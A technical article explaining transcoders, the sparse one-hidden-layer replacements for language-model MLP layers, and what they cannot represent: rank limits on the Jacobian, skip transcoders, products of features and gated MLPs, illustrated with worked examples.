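# What sparse single-nonlinearity replacements for MLP layers cannot represent

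## Background: MLP layers, transcoders and their error terms

A transcoder is a neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train to imitate a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model in a form people can read. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's outputs by the internal steps that produce them. A transcoder has a single nonlinearity between its input and output, and only a few of its many hidden units are active on any given piece of text. These restrictions make it readable, but they also make some computations difficult or impossible for it. Whatever it fails to reproduce remains as an unexplained error.

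### What an MLP layer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer of the model adds to that vector twice. The attention part of the layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part then works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP as

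MLP(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

where x is the residual-stream vector at one token and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of W_1 belongs to one neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, the bias b_1 shifts that sum, and σ acts on the result. The neuron's output then scales one column of W_2, and the layer adds all the scaled columns, plus b_2, back into the residual stream. There are usually many more neurons than entries in x. (Many recent models use a gated MLP instead, whose hidden units multiply two readings of the input.)

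Because of the nonlinearity σ, the effect of an input direction on an output direction depends on which neurons are active, and this causes most of the difficulty in interpreting MLPs. Without σ, the two matrices would reduce to one, and that effect would be a fixed number.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Interpreting an MLP layer by noting what each neuron responds to often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this is a surname". They usually look for these features as directions in the model's activations, and a single direction can involve thousands of neurons.

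The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one also picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited damage when few features are present at once. For example, a single number h can carry two features, each rarely present and never negative, stored as h = f_1 − f_2. ReLU(h) then returns f_1 and ReLU(−h) returns f_2, except on the rare inputs where both occur. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature in a case like this, while the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer. This is a good reason for feature-recovery methods to apply a nonlinearity after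 a linear readout.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. Either way, explaining how a model computes one feature from another means following a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

### The transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a way around the neurons that earlier authors had proposed without exploring it. They trained a second, wider network on the inputs and outputs of the MLP:

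z = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The entries of z are the transcoder's hidden units, called latents, and the number of latents is the transcoder's width. Latent i has an encoder vector (row i of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (column i of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation. It is better not to call latents "features", as many papers do, because a latent may not match anything the original model represents, and a dictionary of 30 million latents is not evidence that the model has 30 million features.

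On paper this is just another MLP. The difference comes from the loss that training minimizes:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term measures how poorly the transcoder approximates the layer. The second penalizes activation, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the approximation worse. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and papers usually report its average over many tokens.

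The function s comes in several versions, which differ in how they silence latents. Suppose four latents have the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 before s acts on them:

| Version of s | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keep everything above zero | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU | keep values above a learned threshold, here 0.5 for every latent | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| TopK | keep the k largest, here k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

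ReLU with the penalty above is known to make activations too small, because training can lower the penalty by shrinking a latent, say from 2.0 to 1.8, without changing which latents are active. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so training can penalize the number of active latents directly. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the number of active latents. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. A drawback of TopK is that whether a latent stays active depends on how strong the other latents are on that token, whereas with ReLU or JumpReLU it depends only on the latent's own pre-activation.

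A sparse autoencoder has the same encoder, nonlinearity and decoder as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. It describes what the model represents at one point, whereas a transcoder describes how the MLP gets from its input to its output.

### Links that stay the same from input to input

An example from Dunefsky and colleagues shows why this form is attractive. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames, present before an MLP, is needed to activate some feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have worked as well, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when the Polish surname is present, and through the original MLP the answer may change with every sentence. Say the earlier feature reaches the later one through just two ReLU neurons, rather than the thousands in a real layer, with strengths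 3 and −2. When both neurons are on, an extra unit of the earlier feature raises the later one by 1. When only the first is on, it raises the later one by 3, when only the second is on, it lowers it by 2, and when both are off, it has no effect.

Between two transcoder latents in different layers the sum is much simpler. Each part of the model only adds to the residual stream, so when an earlier latent i is active, the vector that reaches a later transcoder contains z_i times the decoder vector of i. The later latent j takes a dot product of that vector with its own encoder vector. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

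z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The bracket contains only trained weights. It is the same for every input, and only z_i varies.

For example, in a residual stream with three entries, suppose an earlier latent that is active on semicolons has decoder vector (2, 0, −1), and a later latent that is active on semicolons inside citations has encoder vector (0.5, 1, −1). The strength of the link between them is the dot product, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is the same on every token. On a token where the semicolon latent has activation 1.5, it contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the citation latent's input. If everything else contributes 0.5 and the bias is −2, the total is 1.5 and the citation latent is active. On another token, the semicolon latent has activation 0.4 and contributes only 0.8. With the other terms unchanged, the total is −0.7 and the citation latent stays at zero.

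The numbers are made up, but the two latents resemble a real pair. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a latent in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and worked out its role without looking at any text on which it was active. They traced its connections back to latents for semicolons on the current token and, through attention, to latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it marked semicolons in citations, and the examples they then looked at, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", supported this guess. They could label the earliest latents from weights alone by multiplying a latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

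A transcoder has a nonlinearity too, but its sparsity makes it easier to analyze than the MLP. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that sparsity makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable in themselves. A link can then start at one latent and end at another, with the nonlinearity inside the latent at the end. In the original MLP, meaningful features are spread across many neurons, and every link between them has nonlinearities in the middle.

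Shi and colleagues stress that the fixed number describes the transcoder, and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder is a good copy. A strong link between two latents also doesn't show that one will activate the other, because activation depends on the threshold and all the other contributions too. Links between tokens also pass through attention, whose pattern changes with the input, and normalization rescales the residual stream by a factor that changes as well. Analysts usually hold the attention pattern and the normalization factor at the values the model computed on the prompt they are studying.

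Interference also makes it hard to read circuits directly from the weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists the strongest fixed links of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of them lead to latents with no visible connection to games. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so pairs that are never active together can still have large dot products. Weighting each link by how often its two latents are active together made the list far more sensible. However, this method requires data as well as weights, and it works badly for links through which one latent suppresses another.

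### What makes a replacement layer analyzable

A transcoder is one kind of replacement layer, a layer trained to stand in for an MLP so that people can read its computation. The arguments for transcoders imply three tests for comparing them with other replacement layers.

1. Few units are active per token. In the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, an average of 88 latents out of 10 million were active on a token. An analyst can look at 88 things.
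2. Someone can describe the condition under which each unit activates.
3. The connections between units do not have to be recomputed for every input.

An ordinary MLP does badly on all of them. A transcoder meets the first by construction and the third within the limits just described. The second is more a matter of judgement, because the condition is mathematically simple (one weighted sum of the input above a threshold) but its meaning has to be inferred from examples. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder latents mixed with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents to be interpretable, 8 possibly so and 1 not, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the autoencoder. The sample is small, and the judgements rest on the inputs that activate each latent most. Ameisen and colleagues could check more strictly in two-digit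 addition, by plotting a latent's response to every possible problem, and found that they had mislabelled several. One latent that responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 had looked from its text examples like a latent for any sum ending in 5.

None of these tests involves accuracy. A layer that always put out the same average vector would pass them all and explain nothing.

### The error term and how to measure it

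The error term is the MLP's output minus the replacement layer's output on a given token. It is a vector, and each token has a separate one at each replaced layer. Two measures of its size recur in the literature.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared length of the error, averaged over many tokens, divided by the variance of the true output. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a replacement that always outputs the average. Some papers instead report R², or "explained variance", which equals 1 − FVU.

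KL divergence measures what the error does to the model's predictions. An experimenter runs the model once as it is and once with the replacement layer in place, and compares the probabilities p and q that the two runs assign to each possible next token:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

If only two tokens are possible and the replacement changes their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.08 (with natural logarithms). It is zero if the probabilities don't change. Dunefsky and colleagues used a related measure, the increase in the model's prediction loss after the swap.

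The two measures can disagree, because FVU weights every direction by its variance, even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that used 593 latents on the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. A version trained both to keep the KL divergence low and to match later activations used two, and disturbing the direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An error can therefore matter a lot despite a small FVU, or be mostly harmless despite a large one. Neither measure tests mechanism, the steps that produce an output. A replacement could match every output in its training data and still compute them differently.

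Researchers analyzing a particular prompt encounter the error term in the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate outputs. Each edge is a contribution of the kind worked out above, an activation times a weight. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's initial, and from those latents to the output.

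The graph also has error nodes, each containing the error term for one token and layer. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model on transcoder outputs alone, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so when one helps push a later latent over its threshold, an analyst tracing that latent's causes can't go back any further than the error node. Ge and colleagues remove these nodes before looking for circuits. Every starting point in the resulting graph has an interpretation, but the contributions no longer add up to what the model computed.

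## What a sparse layer cannot represent: width, active latents and rank

By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs as closely as desired, provided it has enough units. A transcoder is a network with one hidden layer, and an MLP layer computes a continuous function, so a transcoder with enough units can approximate any MLP layer equally closely on such a region.

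But the theorem covers only outputs, and it doesn't limit the number of units or how many are active at once. People who want to read a layer's computation care about those limits and about how the outputs are computed. So "cannot represent" can mean that no transcoder with a given L0 can match the layer's outputs, however wide it is. It can mean that some transcoder can match them, but only with more latents than anyone could train. Or it can mean that a transcoder of reasonable size matches the outputs but computes them by steps the model does not use.

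### An example of each meaning

A transcoder with only one active latent (an L0 of 1) cannot copy two numbers, giving the output (x_1, x_2), if "copying" includes responding correctly to small changes. Near any input, the transcoder's output is a fixed vector plus one activation times one decoder vector, so it can only move along that decoder vector. But raising x_1 should move the output in one direction and raising x_2 should move it in another. Extra latents don't help, because only one is active at a time.

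A wide enough transcoder can still approximate the outputs. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, we can divide the square of possible inputs into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 and give each cell its own latent. With TopK and k = 1, suitable encoder vectors and biases activate the latent whose cell centre is nearest, and its decoder vector outputs that centre. Each number is then off by at most about 0.05. Copying ten numbers this way takes 10^10 latents. Fewer are needed if each latent follows the map along one direction, but the count still grows about tenfold with each additional number. Using k = 1 is an extreme case. With more active latents, the transcoder can combine them in many ways, and the width it needs falls quickly.

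A transcoder is linear wherever its set of active latents stays the same. If its slope differs from the target's in some direction, the error grows steadily in that direction, so the transcoder can be accurate only across a thin slab, and covering the whole region takes many slabs. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) contains an argument of this form about a different family of networks, in which every linear piece stays at least a fixed distance from the map it is meant to approximate.

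The cell construction also depends on TopK, in which latents compete. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on everything beyond its threshold, so if it is active anywhere on a straight line of inputs, it is active at one end or the other. With a cap of 50 active latents per input, at most 100 can be active anywhere on the line, and the output can have at most 100 bends or jumps. A layer of any width then cannot approximate the outputs or the slopes of a function that zigzags 200 times along the line, so universal approximation fails under such a cap. The cap probably matters less in real layers, because normalization gives their inputs similar lengths, and a straight line between two of them passes through points that never occur as inputs.

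The last digit of the sum of two digits illustrates the third meaning. A transcoder can get every answer right by storing them in 100 latents, one for each pair of digits, with only one active at a time. But the model might instead place the ten digits around a circle and add angles, in which case the transcoder would misrepresent how the model gets its answers. If someone moved an input halfway from 6 to 7, the circle would give an answer in between, while the transcoder might not. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, believe that something like this happens in practice. They describe the transcoder latents for single sums, such as 6 plus 9, as accurate in some sense, but inefficient and lacking structure that the model has. They also expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an "astronomical number of features".

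### The rank limit

The example with two numbers generalizes to any transcoder. The general version uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each entry of a layer's output changes with a small change in each entry of its input.

Write e_i for the encoder vector of latent i, d_i for its decoder vector and b_i for its encoder bias, and let A be the set of latents active at the input x. With ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, an active latent has the activation e_i · x + b_i, and the others are zero. The output is therefore

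ŷ = b_dec + Σ (e_i · x + b_i) d_i, summed over i in A

A small change in x usually leaves A as it was. Only the term e_i · x then changes, and the Jacobian is

J_T = Σ d_i e_iᵀ, summed over i in A

Each term is the outer product of d_i and e_i, a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is entry r of d_i times entry c of e_i. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can move. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of d_i, so its output can move only along d_i and its rank is 1. A sum of L0 such matrices has rank at most L0.

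Let x have three entries and let two latents be active, with encoder vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Adding a small amount to the first entry of x and subtracting the same amount from the third changes neither dot product, so the transcoder's output stays the same. Such a direction exists whenever there are fewer active latents than entries of x. In real transcoders most directions are like this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, with an average of 47 active latents on a residual stream of 2,560 entries. On a typical token, at least 2,513 of the 2,560 independent directions have no effect on its output, as long as the change is too small to switch a latent on or off, whereas the original layer could respond to all 2,560.

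The output is similarly restricted, because it equals the bias b_dec plus a weighted sum of L0 decoder vectors. For any one set of active latents, it therefore lies in an L0-dimensional subspace shifted by the bias. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that this may be why sparse replacements fit badly when few latents are active. The restriction on the output is looser than the one on the Jacobian, though, because the subspace changes from token to token. On a single token, one latent whose decoder vector pointed along the true output would be enough to match that output. A transcoder can thus have a small FVU on ordinary text and still respond wrongly when the input changes a little. Researchers change inputs when they test a circuit by strengthening or removing a feature, so comparing Jacobians as well as outputs is useful.

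### The best possible match

How closely can a matrix of rank K match the layer's true Jacobian J? The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

cos(J, M) = Σ J_rc M_rc / (‖J‖ ‖M‖)

The sum is over all entries, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. The cosine is 1 when M equals J up to a positive factor, and 0 when the two matrices are orthogonal.

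The answer comes from the singular value decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of outer products,

J = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

in which the input directions v_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions u_i. The singular values σ_i give the strength of each response, from the largest down. Let M be any matrix of rank K, with singular values m_1 to m_K. By a standard inequality of von Neumann's, the sum in the numerator is at most σ_1 m_1 + … + σ_K m_K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(σ_1² + … + σ_K²) times √(m_1² + … + m_K²), and the second factor is just ‖M‖. Since ‖J‖² is the sum of all the squared singular values, dividing by ‖J‖ ‖M‖ leaves

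best cosine = √( (σ_1² + … + σ_K²) / (sum of all σ_i²) )

The sum of the first K terms of J reaches this value, so the best cosine is the square root of the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that comes from the top K. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the same quantity and call it the SVD ceiling.

If a layer has 1,000 equal singular values and a transcoder has 50 active latents, the top 50 singular values make up 5 percent of the total, and the best possible cosine is √0.05, or about 0.22. Because this limit grows with the square root of the number of active latents, doubling it takes four times as many, and reaching 0.9 would take 810. Neither training nor a wider transcoder can raise the cosine above these limits.

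The result depends heavily on how fast the singular values fall:

| 1,000 singular values | Share of the squares in the top 50 | Best cosine with 50 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| all equal | 5% | 0.22 |
| σ_i proportional to 1/√i | 60% | 0.78 |
| σ_i proportional to 1/i | 99% | 0.99 |

The rank limit hardly matters with the steepest of these spectra, so whether it matters for a language model has to be measured. If the Gemma 3 4B layer above had 2,560 equal singular values, which is the worst case, no transcoder with 47 active latents could reach a cosine above √(47/2,560), or about 0.14. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3 for the trained transcoder, so the layer's singular values can't all be equal. They also found that, in late layers, the same number of the layer's own neurons came closer to the true Jacobian with the same limit on rank, so rank can't be the whole reason for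 the transcoder's low score.

Strong responses dominate the cosine, much as high-variance directions dominate FVU, so a replacement could miss hundreds of weak responses that matter to the model's predictions and still score well.

### What a plain linear map costs

Even a function as simple as a linear map is hard for a transcoder to represent if the map uses many dimensions at once.

Consider a layer that copies 100 numbers, all of them usually nonzero. A single ReLU latent cannot copy a number that may be positive or negative, but two can do it together:

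x_i = ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(−x_i)

Copying a number x_i takes two latents, one that is active when x_i is positive and one that is active when it is negative. Copying 100 numbers therefore takes 200 latents, of which 100 are active on almost every input. The same is true of any other linear map of rank 100, because only the decoder vectors have to change.

The Jacobian of the copying map has rank 100, so any ReLU layer that computes the map needs at least 100 active latents. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, the smallest possible width is 200. Far from zero, the biases no longer affect which latents are active, so a latent that is active at x is inactive at −x. The layer therefore needs one set of 100 latents for x and a separate set of 100 for −x.

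On a bounded region, half the width is enough. If no x_i is below −10, then ReLU(x_i + 10) − 10 equals x_i, so 100 latents with large biases suffice. But these latents are active on every input, so they are useless for interpretation and L0 is still 100. The transcoder with 47 active latents could not reproduce all 100 coordinates this way, even if it used every active latent to do so.

An existing ReLU layer usually can't absorb a linear map without adding hidden units, either. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves a theorem about ReLU layers with no biases, d input entries and 4d hidden units. Such a layer can absorb an added copy of its input without growing only if at least d of its hidden units meet a special condition on their weights.

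### The skip transcoder

If linear maps are expensive for latents, the obvious remedy is to give the transcoder a linear map of its own. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed this under the name of skip transcoder:

ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

W_skip is a matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output, bypassing the latents. It starts at zero and is trained together with the other parameters. Paulo and colleagues chose this form because of the rank limit. They note that a ReLU MLP divides its input space into regions and applies a relatively high-rank linear map in each, whereas a transcoder with few active latents applies only a low-rank one. With the skip path, the Jacobian becomes W_skip plus the sum of outer products, which can have full rank at any L0.

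They trained skip transcoders on four language models (Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B), using eight billion tokens for each. They also reported results for plain transcoders only on Pythia 160M, so only those results show what the skip path contributes. The table gives FVU for six of that model's layers, and the percentage increase in the model's prediction loss when a transcoder replaces the MLP.

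| Layer | FVU, plain | FVU, skip | Loss increase, plain | Loss increase, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 14.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 13.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The skip path removed between a quarter and a half of the unexplained variance, except at layer 0, where there was little error to begin with. The gain was largest at layer 4. Evidently, much of what these MLP layers do is apply the same linear map to every token, and the plain transcoder was either using latents to represent that map or leaving it in the error term.

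The latents did not become harder to interpret. To score them, Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples on which it was active. The model then used the explanation in two tests on new examples. In detection, it judged whether the latent would be active on a passage, and in fuzzing, it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones on which the latent was active. With 32 active latents out of 32,768 on Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder scored 78.7 percent on detection and 85.4 percent on fuzzing, and the skip transcoder scored 80.9 and 86.4. A sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output scored 70.2 and 74.6. With 64 active latents, the skip transcoder scored 3 to 4 points higher than the plain one on both tests.

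These differences between plain and skip transcoders are small, and the comparison contains some noise. The plain transcoder increased loss by 1.23 percent with 32 active latents and by 1.46 percent with 64, although more active latents should make the increase smaller. The skip transcoder's loss increase fell as expected, from 0.73 to 0.59 percent. On the three larger models, skip transcoders beat sparse autoencoders on every score, but a plain transcoder might have done so too.

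A skip path can explain variance in the output that has no bearing on the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement layer from a model's most active neurons, adding a learned skip path lowered FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. Their case differs from a plain transcoder's because their layer already had a trained linear map on its output, and they trained it partly to keep the KL divergence low.

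### What the skip path cannot do

W_skip is the same matrix on every input. Suppose a layer applies one linear map to English text and a different one to French text, each of rank 100. If W_skip equals the English map, English tokens need few active latents, but on French tokens the latents must supply the whole difference between the two maps, which can have a rank of 100 or more. If W_skip is the average of the maps, the latents must supply half the difference in each language, and this has the same rank as the whole difference.

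The formula for the best cosine still applies, but the latents now have to match J(x) − W_skip, where J(x) is the true Jacobian at the input x. The skip path helps to the extent that J(x) stays the same from token to token. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states this point more formally in a proposition about a network's residual blocks. Only the part of a block's computation that is affine (a linear map plus a constant) in what the skip path carries can move into that path. Moving anything else would require a change that depends on the input.

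Experiments also show that a fixed map is not enough. At the four layers of Gemma 2 2B for which Paulo and colleagues report results, skip transcoders left between 18 and 33 percent of the variance unexplained. Oldfield and colleagues trained skip transcoders on four models with up to 3 billion parameters and compared them with a sparse mixture of linear maps, which selects different maps for different tokens. The mixture raised the prediction loss less than the skip transcoders did at every level of sparsity they tried. In their mixtures, one map came to be shared across tokens, so the others could specialize. They think the skip path in a skip transcoder plays a similar role, but its other units are ordinary latents of rank 1.

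The skip path is also dense, meaning that in general every entry of its output depends on every entry of its input. L0 doesn't include this computation. The residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries, so if W_skip has full rank in that model, reproducing the skip path with latents would take at least 2,048 active ones, compared with the 32 counted in the reported L0.

The skip path meets one requirement for a readable layer, because its connections don't have to be recomputed for each input. An active latent i in an earlier layer now also affects a later latent j through W_skip, by z_i times the fixed number e_j · (W_skip d_i), apart from the normalization factors that analysts already hold constant. For this kind of reason, Paulo and colleagues think it unlikely that the skip path interferes with finding circuits, though they did not test this. But the skip path links nearly every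 earlier latent to nearly every later one, and none of these links passes through a latent that someone could label. Paulo and colleagues suggest decomposing W_skip by its singular values, but leave that to future work. Their interpretability scores grade only the latents, so the scores could be just as high even if the skip path produced almost all of a layer's output.

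## Products of features and gated MLPs

A skip path can reproduce any linear map that a layer applies to every token, but it cannot reproduce a product of two features. Suppose the features have strengths x and y, both between 0 and 1, and the layer writes xy along one output direction. A small increase in x then raises the output by y times that increase. The slope with respect to x therefore depends on y, whereas a fixed matrix would give the same slope for every y.

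A product is difficult for a transcoder to represent because it depends on two linear functions of the input, while each latent applies its nonlinearity to only one, such as x + y or 2x − y. Rank is not the obstacle here, because the output moves along a single direction.

### A single latent

If x and y can only be 0 (feature absent) or 1 (fully present), their product is a logical AND. One latent computes it exactly, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

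For inputs between 0 and 1, the same latent can be off by as much as 0.25. At x = y = 0.5, for example, the product is 0.25 but the latent is still zero. Changing the nonlinearity doesn't help much. A latent that reads x + y gives the same output for (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), whose products are 0.25 and 0, so it must be off by at least 0.125 on one of them. A latent that reads a different linear combination of x and y also gives the same output for some inputs with different products, but those inputs lie along a different line.

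### From products to squares

Several latents can do better, because a product is a difference of two squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

If s = (x + y)/2 and d = (x − y)/2, then xy = s² − d². For example, if x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, then s = 0.7 and d = 0.2, and 0.49 − 0.04 gives the correct product, 0.45. Latents can approximate each square because it depends on only one linear combination of x and y. The number of latents needed for a product therefore depends on how many are needed to approximate t² for t between 0 and 1.

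With ReLU latents, the natural approach is to add up hinges, functions that are flat up to a threshold and rise in a straight line after it:

t² ≈ (1/N) ReLU(t) + (2/N) [ReLU(t − 1/N) + ReLU(t − 2/N) + … + ReLU(t − (N−1)/N)]

Each hinge makes the slope steeper, so the sum is a chain of N straight segments that touches the curve at every multiple of 1/N. Between neighbouring touching points a and b, the chain lies above the curve by (t − a)(b − t), which reaches its maximum of 1/(4N²) at the midpoint. The largest error is 0.01 with five hinges and 0.0001 with 50.

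However, a hinge stays active once t passes its threshold, so about Nt of the hinges are active at t, and all of them are active near t = 1.

TopK latents can approximate t² with tangent lines instead. The tangent to t² at a point m is the line 2mt − m², which lies below the curve by (t − m)², so the tangent with m nearest to t is the highest one at t. We divide the range into N equal intervals and give the interval with midpoint m a latent with encoder weight 2m, bias −m² and decoder weight 1. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the largest latent, which is the one whose midpoint is nearest to t, and its value approximates t². Since t is at most 1/(2N) from the nearest midpoint, the error is again at most 1/(4N²), but only one latent is active.

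For N = 5, the midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At t = 0.62, the values of the five tangents are 0.114, 0.282, 0.370, 0.378 and 0.306. TopK keeps the largest, 0.378, and the true square is 0.384. The five hinges give 0.388, with four latents active.

Slopes are harder to match than outputs. In both constructions the slope is off by up to 1/N, so making the output error a hundred times smaller makes the slope error only ten times smaller. A replacement layer therefore needs more latents to respond correctly to small changes in a feature than to match the outputs alone.

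### Why ReLU cannot trade width for sparsity

A different arrangement of ReLU latents can keep somewhat fewer of them active. Some hinges can open towards smaller values of t, so that half of the latents are active near one end and half near the other. But the limit on bends that prevents ReLU and JumpReLU layers from representing zigzag functions applies here too. With at most K latents active on any input, the output along a straight line has at most 2K + 1 straight pieces.

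On the line where x and y are equal, the product is simply x². One of the pieces must be at least 1/(2K + 1) long, and the best straight line over a stretch of length h misses a square by h²/8. The error is therefore at least

1 / (8 (2K + 1)²)

however wide the layer is. An error of 0.0001 takes at least 18 active latents on some input, and a skip path doesn't change this because it adds no bends. TopK latents compete with one another, so they escape the limit. More accuracy costs a ReLU layer active latents, which extra width cannot replace, while a TopK layer can pay for it in width alone.

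### Both squares at once

The hinge construction also works for the full product. The layer adds hinges for s² and subtracts hinges for d². Each approximation overestimates its square by at most 1/(4N²), so their difference is off by at most 1/(4N²) in either direction.

The number of active latents is roughly N times the larger of x and y, which is inefficient when only one feature is present. With x = 1, y = 0 and hinges 0.2 apart, three latents are active for s² and three for d². The two groups contribute 0.26 and −0.26, so six active latents produce an output of zero. If features are sparse, inputs with only one of the two features are much more common than inputs with both.

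The tangent construction has a different problem. It needs the largest tangent value for s² and the largest for d², but an ordinary TopK layer with k = 2 keeps the two largest values overall, even if both belong to the same square. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, the two largest tangent values for s² are 0.49 and 0.45, while the largest for d² is only 0.04. TopK keeps both s² values and outputs their sum, 0.94, instead of the product, 0.45.

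Adding a constant c to all d² latents, and correcting for it in the output bias, would let the right latent through on this input if c were between 0.41 and 0.49. The product lies in this range, and an input with a different product would need a different constant, so no fixed c works for all inputs.

One solution is to split the latents into two groups and keep the largest in each, but standard TopK transcoders select from all latents together. Another is to use k = 1 and give each small cell of the square its own latent, as for copying two numbers, but have the decoder output the product. This takes far more latents, and the slope inside each cell is close to zero, so the layer barely responds to small changes in its input.

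| Layer that approximates xy | Largest error | Width | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU latent | 0.25 | 1 | at most 1 |
| ReLU hinges for both squares | 0.01 | 11 | up to 6 |
| Tangents with a separate winner for each square | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| Ordinary TopK with k = 1, equal square cells | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |

These are constructions, not measurements, so a trained TopK layer may learn a solution between the last two rows. They also cover only one product, but a layer that computes many products on the same token has to share its active latents among them.

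### Gated MLPs multiply in every hidden unit

In most current open models, MLP layers routinely compute products. Early transformers applied ReLU or GELU (a smoothed ReLU) to a single reading per neuron. Gated layers have largely replaced these (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Prox*). The most common version is SwiGLU, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, describe SwiGLU as part of a template on which the field has converged. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which differs from SwiGLU only in using GELU as its nonlinearity.

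Write v for the input vector of the layer, since x now stands for a feature. A SwiGLU neuron has two weight vectors, w_gate and w_up, and takes two readings:

g = w_gate · v and u = w_up · v

Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

and the neuron adds a times its output vector w_down to the residual stream. SiLU is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for very negative g, so the neuron multiplies its two readings when the gate is open and does almost nothing when it is closed:

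| g | SiLU(g) | Activation when u = 2 | Plain product gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −10 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 9.93 | 10 |

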